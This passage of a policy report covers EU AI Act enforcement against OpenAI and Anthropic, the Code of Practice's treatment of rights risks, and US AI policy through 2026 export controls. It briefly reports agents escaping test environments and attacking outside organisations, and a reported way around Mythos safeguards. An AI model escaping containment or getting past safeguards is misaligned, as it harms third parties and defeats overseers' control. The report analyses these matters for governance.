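Providers of these models must report incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report on an earlier incident from the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the Commission received it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported in time.

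### The dispute over testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. The incidents happened during tests, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can penalise the companies for them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute.

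Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell said that the legislators had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He considered it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Companies normally put a product into service by supplying it for its intended use, and nobody supplied these agents to the organisations they attacked.

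An unnamed Commission official interpreted the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but that it would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why an authority would want this power, but only the legislators could grant it, and Article 2(8) contains no express exception for accidental escapes.

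That article has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it does not fit this case well. The Act uses that phrase for temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, but the developers here meant the agents to stay inside the test environment.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If a company already sells a model in the EU and the model escapes during further tests, the escape could show that the company's risk assessment was poor. The argument is weaker for a model the company has never released. Even then, the Commission could ask whether the company had applied what it learned from the escape to the models it does sell.

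The dispute therefore matters more for fines than for information requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and must be able to show how they manage the risks of those models. To impose a fine for the escape itself, the Commission would have to prove that the Act applied to the company's conduct at the time.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Those assumptions fit poorly with an agent that can act for long periods and use outside tools. Such an agent can affect the outside world during a test, even if no one has decided to release the product.

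### Staff and outside checks

Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced and says there are also few independent evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models. He cites the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

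That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit, although the comparison is rough because other units also work on these models. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but most of its members have academic jobs. Christoph notes that the 2026 amendment, still under negotiation when he wrote, would also make the AI Office responsible for some AI systems built on their developers' own models.

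In an open letter that Uuk reports, Pour Demain and two other organisations raised the related problem that providers declare their own training compute and test results. They want the EU to develop its own ways to check these declarations. Article 92 already gives officials the legal power to do much of this. Using that power on several models at once would take evaluators who can repeat a developer's tests and recognise when important ones are missing.

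### Possible investigations

Formal proceedings may follow. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, the interpretation that Scannell and other lawyers dispute. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds the Commission's response that it had only sent information requests and was still assessing the replies.

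Proceedings could take a long time to lead to a penalty. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened a case against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

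## How the Code of Practice ranked rights risks and safety risks

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, but it does not list those risks. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do the assessment, and providers can follow it to show that they meet their duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and government representatives took part.

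The chairs produced three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. Each version set out which systemic risks a provider must assess in every case. The first draft listed six, including large-scale discrimination, which is not among the four in the final text. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which names fundamental rights, did not change during this period.

### The lists, draft by draft

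The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required signatories to treat six risks as systemic, including discrimination, which it covered in a single line about "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". It said signatories "may identify" others, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs wrote this list before settling the criteria for a systemic risk, and asked readers what those criteria should be.

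In comments on this draft, the digital-rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wanted a broader entry on discrimination and called the term "large-scale" unnecessary. It also urged the drafters to weigh the probability of each risk as openly as its severity.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had five "selected" risks. The chairs moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight and kept discrimination, adding examples such as a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many applications built on it. They put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on a separate list of "additional risks for consideration". One passage committed companies to considering these additional risks, but another only invited them to draw on the list.

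The December draft still required providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the March draft made this optional. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre history of the drafting, recounts criticism that wrongly attributes the change to the December draft.

The Commission published the next draft on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Four compulsory risks remained. The chairs added discrimination to the list that already included privacy and free expression, and renamed the list "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reproduces this list. It also included major accidents, financial stability and the environment,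 so the chairs had made many safety risks optional as well.

| Version | Risks to assess in every case | Discrimination | Privacy and other rights risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Company may add them |
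| December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | On a list "for consideration" |
| March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional | Optional |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four as in March | Company must check whether it is systemic | Company must check whether they are systemic |

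The move to the optional list reduced what companies had to do. They had to define tiers of danger in advance for each compulsory risk, including a tier they considered unacceptable, but the March draft made these tiers optional for all other risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that a company would therefore not have to set any level of discrimination at which it would withhold a model. Outside assessors would not have made up for this, because they only had to examine the risks the company had selected.

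### The objection to the March draft

Civil-society participants protested to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. Pour Demain and The Future Society, which also work on the safety of advanced models, signed too, so the dispute did not simply divide rights campaigners from people worried about dangerous capabilities.

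They argued mainly that the Act itself names fundamental rights in Article 3(65) and bias in Recital 110. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Act in Parliament, add that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for AI developers. The mention of bias was therefore deliberate and reflected a list that other governments had already accepted.

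CDT also cited other provisions of the Act to support its argument. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Commission may write its own technical rules if a European standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT thought it odd that a standard could fail for this reason while the Code could treat the same rights as optional.

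Several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Virkkunen. According to the joint letter, they argued that the Code should not narrow systemic risks further, because these risks are already significant due to the models' reach or foreseeable effects.

### The drafters' reasons

According to their critics, the chairs based their legal argument on the opening words of the definition, which require a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Bias also occurs in simple software, so it does not obviously qualify. Help with designing a pathogen qualifies more clearly, because only a very capable model can give a non-expert much useful help.

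They also argued that other rules were better suited to rights risks. The March draft referred to the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. CDT replied with a list of gaps:

- Software built on a powerful model may not be high-risk under the AI Act, and most private companies do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.
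- The maker of a high-risk hiring tool must reduce risks that it can control through design, but it often cannot retrain the model underneath.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The GDPR applies to some models, but the EU's data-protection authorities decide which ones case by case. CDT's reply is even stronger now than in March 2025, because the chairs were relying partly on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed for uses such as hiring.

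The remaining argument for a short list was that it would make compliance easier, because many companies already used safety frameworks built around similar risks. The joint letter replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. Existing practice shows which tests are feasible, but it is a poor guide to what the law requires, since the Act was meant to make companies do things they were not already doing.

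Critics suspected that lobbying had influenced the change. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a March workshop spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. These reports make the suspicion reasonable, but they do not establish why the chairs moved discrimination.

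### Both readings against the text

Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, and it treats reach and effects on fundamental rights as part of that condition. A harm to millions of people easily meets it, but someone still has to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Civil-society groups tend to skip this step when they interpret the article.

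The narrow reading also has a problem, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly on the basis of how many businesses use it. If the provider of such a model had to assess only dangers that come from exceptional capabilities, it might have little to assess, and the classification would achieve almost nothing.

Much depends on what "specific" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three interpretations:

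| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The whole category of risk | Very little qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation |
| The level of risk | A risk qualifies if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models |
| Nothing, as long as the most advanced models have the capability | Almost any harm qualifies, including harm from ordinary text generation |

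The chairs could not have relied on the interpretation based on categories, because it would have removed cyber offence from their list. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but conclude that the interpretation based on the level of risk fits the current law best. That interpretation matches Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The most permissive interpretation fits badly with Article 51, which measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute.

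Whether discrimination is a systemic risk is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which larger models, with suitable training, showed less explicit bias. Other studies found that implicit bias increased with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. CDT cites a study in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues nonetheless conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, mainly because companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more.

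The December draft also weakens the chairs' legal argument. In it, they said they had selected risks partly by considering whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities, and large-scale illegal discrimination was among the risks they selected. The Act's wording was the same in March, so it cannot alone explain why they changed their minds.

Neither side's reading therefore fully fits the Act. The Act does not make every rights risk systemic, although some critics implied that it does, but companies still may not ignore a rights risk that meets the definition. The chairs had a good practical reason for a shorter list, which they had mentioned in December. A model's developer must be able to assess the risk meaningfully. The developer can test directly whether a model writes working attack software, but whether the model discriminates in hiring depends partly on the employer's instructions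 and on how the employer uses the answers.

### Appendix 1 of the final Code

The chairs dropped the optional list from the final text of 10 July 2025 but kept the four compulsory risks. Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk that match the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65), so fundamental rights are among them. Appendix 1.4 then gives the four "specified" systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
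- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these four risks and are also expected to identify others. A provider can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it cannot remove cyber offence from its assessment. The final Code therefore still makes some distinction between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it as one that no longer does.

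Hacker and colleagues call the absence of fundamental rights from the specified risks a significant gap. The specified risk of harmful manipulation covers these rights only to a limited extent, such as when someone uses a model to interfere in an election.

For every other risk, Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure. The provider lists risks that could come from the model and be systemic, based on the five types. It must take into account research, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Signatories "will identify" these risks, which is firmer wording than the March draft's "potential consideration".

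### A discrimination risk worked through the procedure

Suppose the provider in the earlier example has not yet released the model on which 300 software companies will build hiring tools. Studies of the provider's older models suggest a bias against CVs with foreign-sounding names. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, and the harm could be large, so the provider should put this risk on its list.

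It must then analyse the risk using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. Three are essential and repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Others, such as speed and difficulty of reversal, only strengthen the case. Spread across the value chain is easy to show, because 300 products would inherit the same bias. An effect on the EU market is also plausible because, as Hacker and colleagues argue, biased hiring keeps employers from finding the most suitable workers.

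The difficult condition is again specificity. Imagine that the old model wrongly marked down 4 in every 100 affected applicants and scored a million of them a year, while the new one marks down 3 in 100. Employers trust the new model more, so it scores 20 million:

old model: 1,000,000 × 0.04 = 40,000 people

new model: 20,000,000 × 0.03 = 600,000 people

The new model is less biased but harms 15 times as many people. If the provider looks only at the error rate, it will conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and end its analysis. If it looks at total harm, it has good reason to call the risk systemic, because employers adopted the model for its capabilities. The Code gives some support to looking at total harm. Under its recitals, providers should take trends in adoption into account when they identify systemic risks, and Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias among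 the possible sources of risk.

If the provider decides that the risk is systemic, it must treat that risk much like the specified ones. It develops scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the risk and monitors it after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it, for example through further training, and assess it again. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market.

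The company that wants to sell the model first decides whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk, whereas it would skip that step for biological weapons and move directly to risk scenarios. It has to document its reasoning, so the AI Office can disagree, but the Office would need enough staff and evidence to do so.

### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online account of the drafting. Amazon and IBM also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four specified risks, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

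Companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, must still comply with Article 55 and assess systemic risks under the Act's definition, which does not rank them. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still question a signatory about discrimination that the company had decided was not systemic.

xAI's chatbot Grok later produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues treat this as an almost perfect example of a systemic risk created by combining a model with a platform. Under the chapter xAI had signed, it had to assess the risk of biological weapons in every case. It had to treat intimate images as a systemic risk only if its own analysis led to that result. It could have argued that much less advanced models can also make such images, so the risk was not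 specific to high-impact capabilities. The 2026 amendment dealt with AI-generated sexual material through new bans in Article 5, which do not depend on the definition of systemic risk.

### A fixed definition and a movable ranking

The legislators put both concerns in one definition, which gave rights groups a legal argument they could not have made about section 4.2 of Biden's order. That argument may well have helped bring about the change between March and July 2025, when searching for rights risks went from optional to compulsory for every company that follows the safety chapter.

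The legislators did not say how much weight to give rights risks and safety risks, so the decision fell to people drafting a voluntary document under pressure from companies and campaigners. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act writes the uncertainty about systemic risk into law instead of resolving it. The Code's history supports that view. The chairs changed the compulsory list twice in four months, and no parliament voted on either change.

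The list could change again at the next review, which Torchio and Goodger expect by 2027 at the latest. They want the AI Office to add more rights risks, including discrimination, but a review could also weaken the procedure for rights risks. Parliament and Council would have to agree to remove fundamental rights from Article 3(65), but the amount of work the Code requires on those rights could change without their agreement.

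## The revocation of the US order and what followed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Some of the agencies' work under the order outlasted it. OMB replaced its rules for government AI within three months, and the new rules gave weaker protection against discrimination. Trump did not set up a new scheme for examining the most capable models until June 2026, and he did so only because of the models' hacking abilities.

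### What ended on 20 January 2025

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order was the 59th on the list. In the opening statement of reasons, Trump criticised Biden's border and climate policies and argued that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) programmes had replaced merit with a "divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy", but he did not mention AI. He also revoked two orders on racial equity. According to Friedler and Selbst, one of them contained the definition of algorithmic discrimination that OMB had used in M-24-10.

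Trump gave his reasons for changing AI policy three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and called some existing policies barriers to innovation. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The complaint about barriers applies most naturally to the reporting duties for developers, and the one about social agendas to the rights provisions.

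The January order required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed.

| Part of Biden's policy | Effect of the revocation | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports from AI developers | Ended at once | None, since the proposed rule apparently never became final |
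| Requests to independent regulators to consider bias | Ended at once | None |
| Guidance that agencies had already published | Stayed in place | Agencies could withdraw it after the review |
| M-24-10 | Stayed in force | OMB had 60 days to revise it |
| Inventories of government AI | Continued, because Congress requires them | Only Congress could end the duty |
| Defense Production Act | Remained available to the president | Only Congress could repeal it |

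Trump also kept the national emergency that Biden's proposals for cloud companies relied on. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a notice sent to Congress in March, he confirmed that the emergency, declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, was still in effect. Trump or a later president could therefore return to the cloud rules without declaring a new emergency.

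### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's new director, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. The new memorandum, M-25-21, directs agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and adopt AI faster, while "maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". It is about a third shorter than M-24-10.

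Vought merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI". An agency's use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or jobs, or human safety. Friedler and Selbst find that the two memoranda cover largely the same systems. However, Vought's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact omits election systems and various educational uses, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. An admissions tool could still meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that it does.

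| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real use | Required, and must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with an analysis of costs and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Independent review | Required | Required |
| Monitoring | Required, with real-world tests at least once a year | Required "where feasible", with no fixed interval for tests |
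| Differences between demographic groups | Agency must measure them and reduce harmful ones | No separate duty |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilot projects |
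| Public feedback | Agency must consult affected communities | Agency must offer a way to comment, where appropriate |
| Failure to comply | Agency must stop using the system | Agency must stop using the system |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the new practices. For systems with extensions under M-24-10, that was about four months later than the old deadline.

The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal. Someone who does not know that software scored her claim has less reason to question the score, and a letter refusing a benefit may not mention AI. Friedler and Selbst see the removal of notice and opt-outs as part of a shift from individual rights to managing risk inside the agency.

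The biggest change concerns discrimination. M-24-10 went further than existing law, whereas Vought mentions only unlawful discrimination and effects that may violate civil-rights law, and asks for "appropriate mitigations". The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. Friedler and Selbst accept that some cuts may have just removed text made redundant by merging the two categories, but they think deliberate weakening is more likely.

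Suppose a benefits agency's fraud tool flags 6 percent of claims from one ethnic group and 2 percent from everyone else, because it relies partly on postcodes. Under M-24-10, the agency had to measure that gap and reduce it if it was harmful, whether or not it was illegal. Under M-25-21, the agency can leave the gap in place once its lawyers decide it is lawful.

Vought could not have removed civil rights altogether, because the AI in Government Act of 2020, one of the statutes behind both memoranda, requires OMB to address them. Trump's December 2020 order on government AI also included respect for civil rights among its principles, and neither he nor Biden withdrew it. This helps explain why the rules for government AI changed less than the rest of Biden's policy.

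Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop in April 2025 that the new guidance kept the core requirements on paper, but that it was not yet clear how faithfully agencies would implement it.

### Disparate impact, "woke AI" and state laws

On 23 April 2025 Trump narrowed what the executive branch treats as unlawful discrimination. In Executive Order 14281 he opposed disparate-impact liability, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination in EU law. Claimants who rely on this doctrine do not have to prove intent. Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority.

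Trump argued that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits, when the law should treat people as individuals. Equalizing selection rates can conflict with treating people as individuals. In the earlier example of a shortlisting tool, equal rates for the two groups would have meant rejecting ten suitable people. But disparate-impact law does not demand equal rates, since an employer can defend a test that produces unequal rates if it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

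The disparate impact doctrine matters for AI because a hiring model can learn from old decisions to prefer men without anyone telling it to, and an applicant would struggle to prove intent. Friedler and Selbst consider disparate impact much more important for algorithmic discrimination than intentional unequal treatment. They also say Trump's statement that the doctrine "violates our Constitution" does not describe current law.

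Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley can still rely on disparate impact, although they can expect less help from federal agencies. The effect on government AI may be greater, because M-25-21 refers agencies to existing law. An agency that adopts Trump's view of that law could treat the gap in the fraud example as lawful unless someone had intended it.

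In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must make these models truthful and ideologically neutral, and may not deliberately build in partisan judgements. Trump gave DEI as the main example of a harmful ideology, and cited models that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. He argued that the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to a political agenda. He limited the order to federal purchases and wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

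Biden's officials had also tried to influence models through government contracts. Young encouraged agencies to ask developers for tests for discriminatory outputs, whereas Trump required contract terms on neutrality. The two aims can overlap, since a model that marks down good CVs because of foreign-sounding names is inaccurate as well as biased. They can also conflict, because an official might regard a developer's correction for bias as a DEI measure.

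In his next order, on 11 December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would be hard for companies, especially start-ups, to follow, and that some states were forcing developers to build in ideological bias. As an example, he cited a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

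Overriding state laws takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so Trump could not do it by signing an order. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The December order still matters for the rights provisions because Trump, who had already withdrawn federal policies on AI discrimination, was now opposing a state that had put anti-discrimination duties on private companies. Biden's order had required companies to report on their most capable models but had given them no new duties on discrimination.

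### Voluntary testing after the reporting duty

After the revocation, developers had no federal duty to report on their most capable models. The government still had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which gave NIST access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for making information about the tests public and did not cover every leading developer.

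In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre was to continue voluntary testing, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, the institute was also to test for discrimination "as appropriate", but Lutnick did not include this.

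The White House made the same distinction in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179. The plan recommended that the centre evaluate the most capable models for national security risks. It also recommended that NIST remove references to DEI from its AI Risk Management Framework, whose companion document had covered bias and weapons together. Trump's officials therefore still wanted the government to test models, although they had dropped compulsory reporting.

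### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had strong hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He wrote that his administration had helped the industry by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, but that advanced AI also raised new national security considerations. Much of the order concerns defence, such as protecting government networks and setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate on fixing software flaws.

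Section 3 deals with the models. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models exceed it. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model in development is covered
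- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of hospitals, banks or power grids, for example, can strengthen their defences early

Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. An analysis in Lawfare called the section "conspicuously hands-off".

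The Congressional Research Service finds that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's order. It also describes an apparent shift in focus from safety, such as making AI systems follow human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

| | Section 4.2 of Biden's order | Section 3 of Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
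| What the government receives | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| Timing | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other partners |
| Dangers covered | Cyber and biological risks, self-replication and influence on real or virtual events | Cyber risks |
| Statute invoked for developers | Defense Production Act | None |

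Access lets officials run their own tests, so a company that takes part in Trump's scheme may reveal more than Biden's order would have required. But officials have less time and see only models whose developers volunteer them. The Congressional Research Service identifies possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days are too few to find a danger. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

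A capability test can also identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold could miss. But a developer has to ask the government for a model's score on a classified benchmark, whereas it can calculate training compute itself in advance.

An analysis in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory, since he invoked no statute and Congress had passed no new law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, nonetheless asked whether officials might use early access to impose informal requirements or win concessions from developers.

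### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used a much stronger power, export controls. On 12 June he told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its newest models. The restriction applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for all customers.

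Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on the letter. A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users who copied the method could have found unknown software flaws and written working code to exploit them.

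The letter rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Under the regulation, the department can tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a service. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the use of these powers was new:

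- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Lutnick treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.
- The regulation concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner in the world.

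A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubt the department already has that power. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives Lutnick's fear a factual basis. The legal objection is to how far he went to address it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory powers.

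In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked the department how it distinguished these models from others and what guidance other developers could use (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

By then the controls had ended. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), after Anthropic had added more safeguards, and the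 company restored access the next day.

### The argument that this is licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on the day of Lutnick's second letter it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July. Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article. Because the framework is secret, outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a paper for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the steps together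 let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, though no single step created a licensing system. A developer that has watched the government force a competitor's product off the market will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same criticism of the June order, citing the loss of access to Fable and the limited release of GPT-5.6.

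The best evidence against this view is the order's text, which rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing. The export controls lasted 18 days and applied to one company. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch. No published rule requires developers to get approval before releasing a model to Americans.

"Licensing" is literally correct for foreign access to the two Anthropic models in June 2026, because Lutnick required a licence. For other releases, it describes an expectation that developers have good reason to hold, and the strength of that expectation depends on what officials would do if a developer refused. A formal licensing law would normally give companies published criteria and a way to appeal. The unpublished framework gives developers less certainty, even if officials seldom intervene.

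Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and access to the courts. One of his fears is that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. He gives no example, but the secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check.

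Trump's administration also intervened more forcefully in the AI market than Biden's did, which reverses the usual comparison between the two presidents. Biden's section 4.2 required reports but gave no official the power to stop a release, and Republicans still called it overreach. Trump revoked it as a barrier to innovation, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick later used another existing statute to take two models off the market. Models had become much better at hacking in the meantime. That is a fair reason to change policy, but it does not settle whether the statute allowed Lutnick's letter.

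### Oversight without the civil-rights provisions

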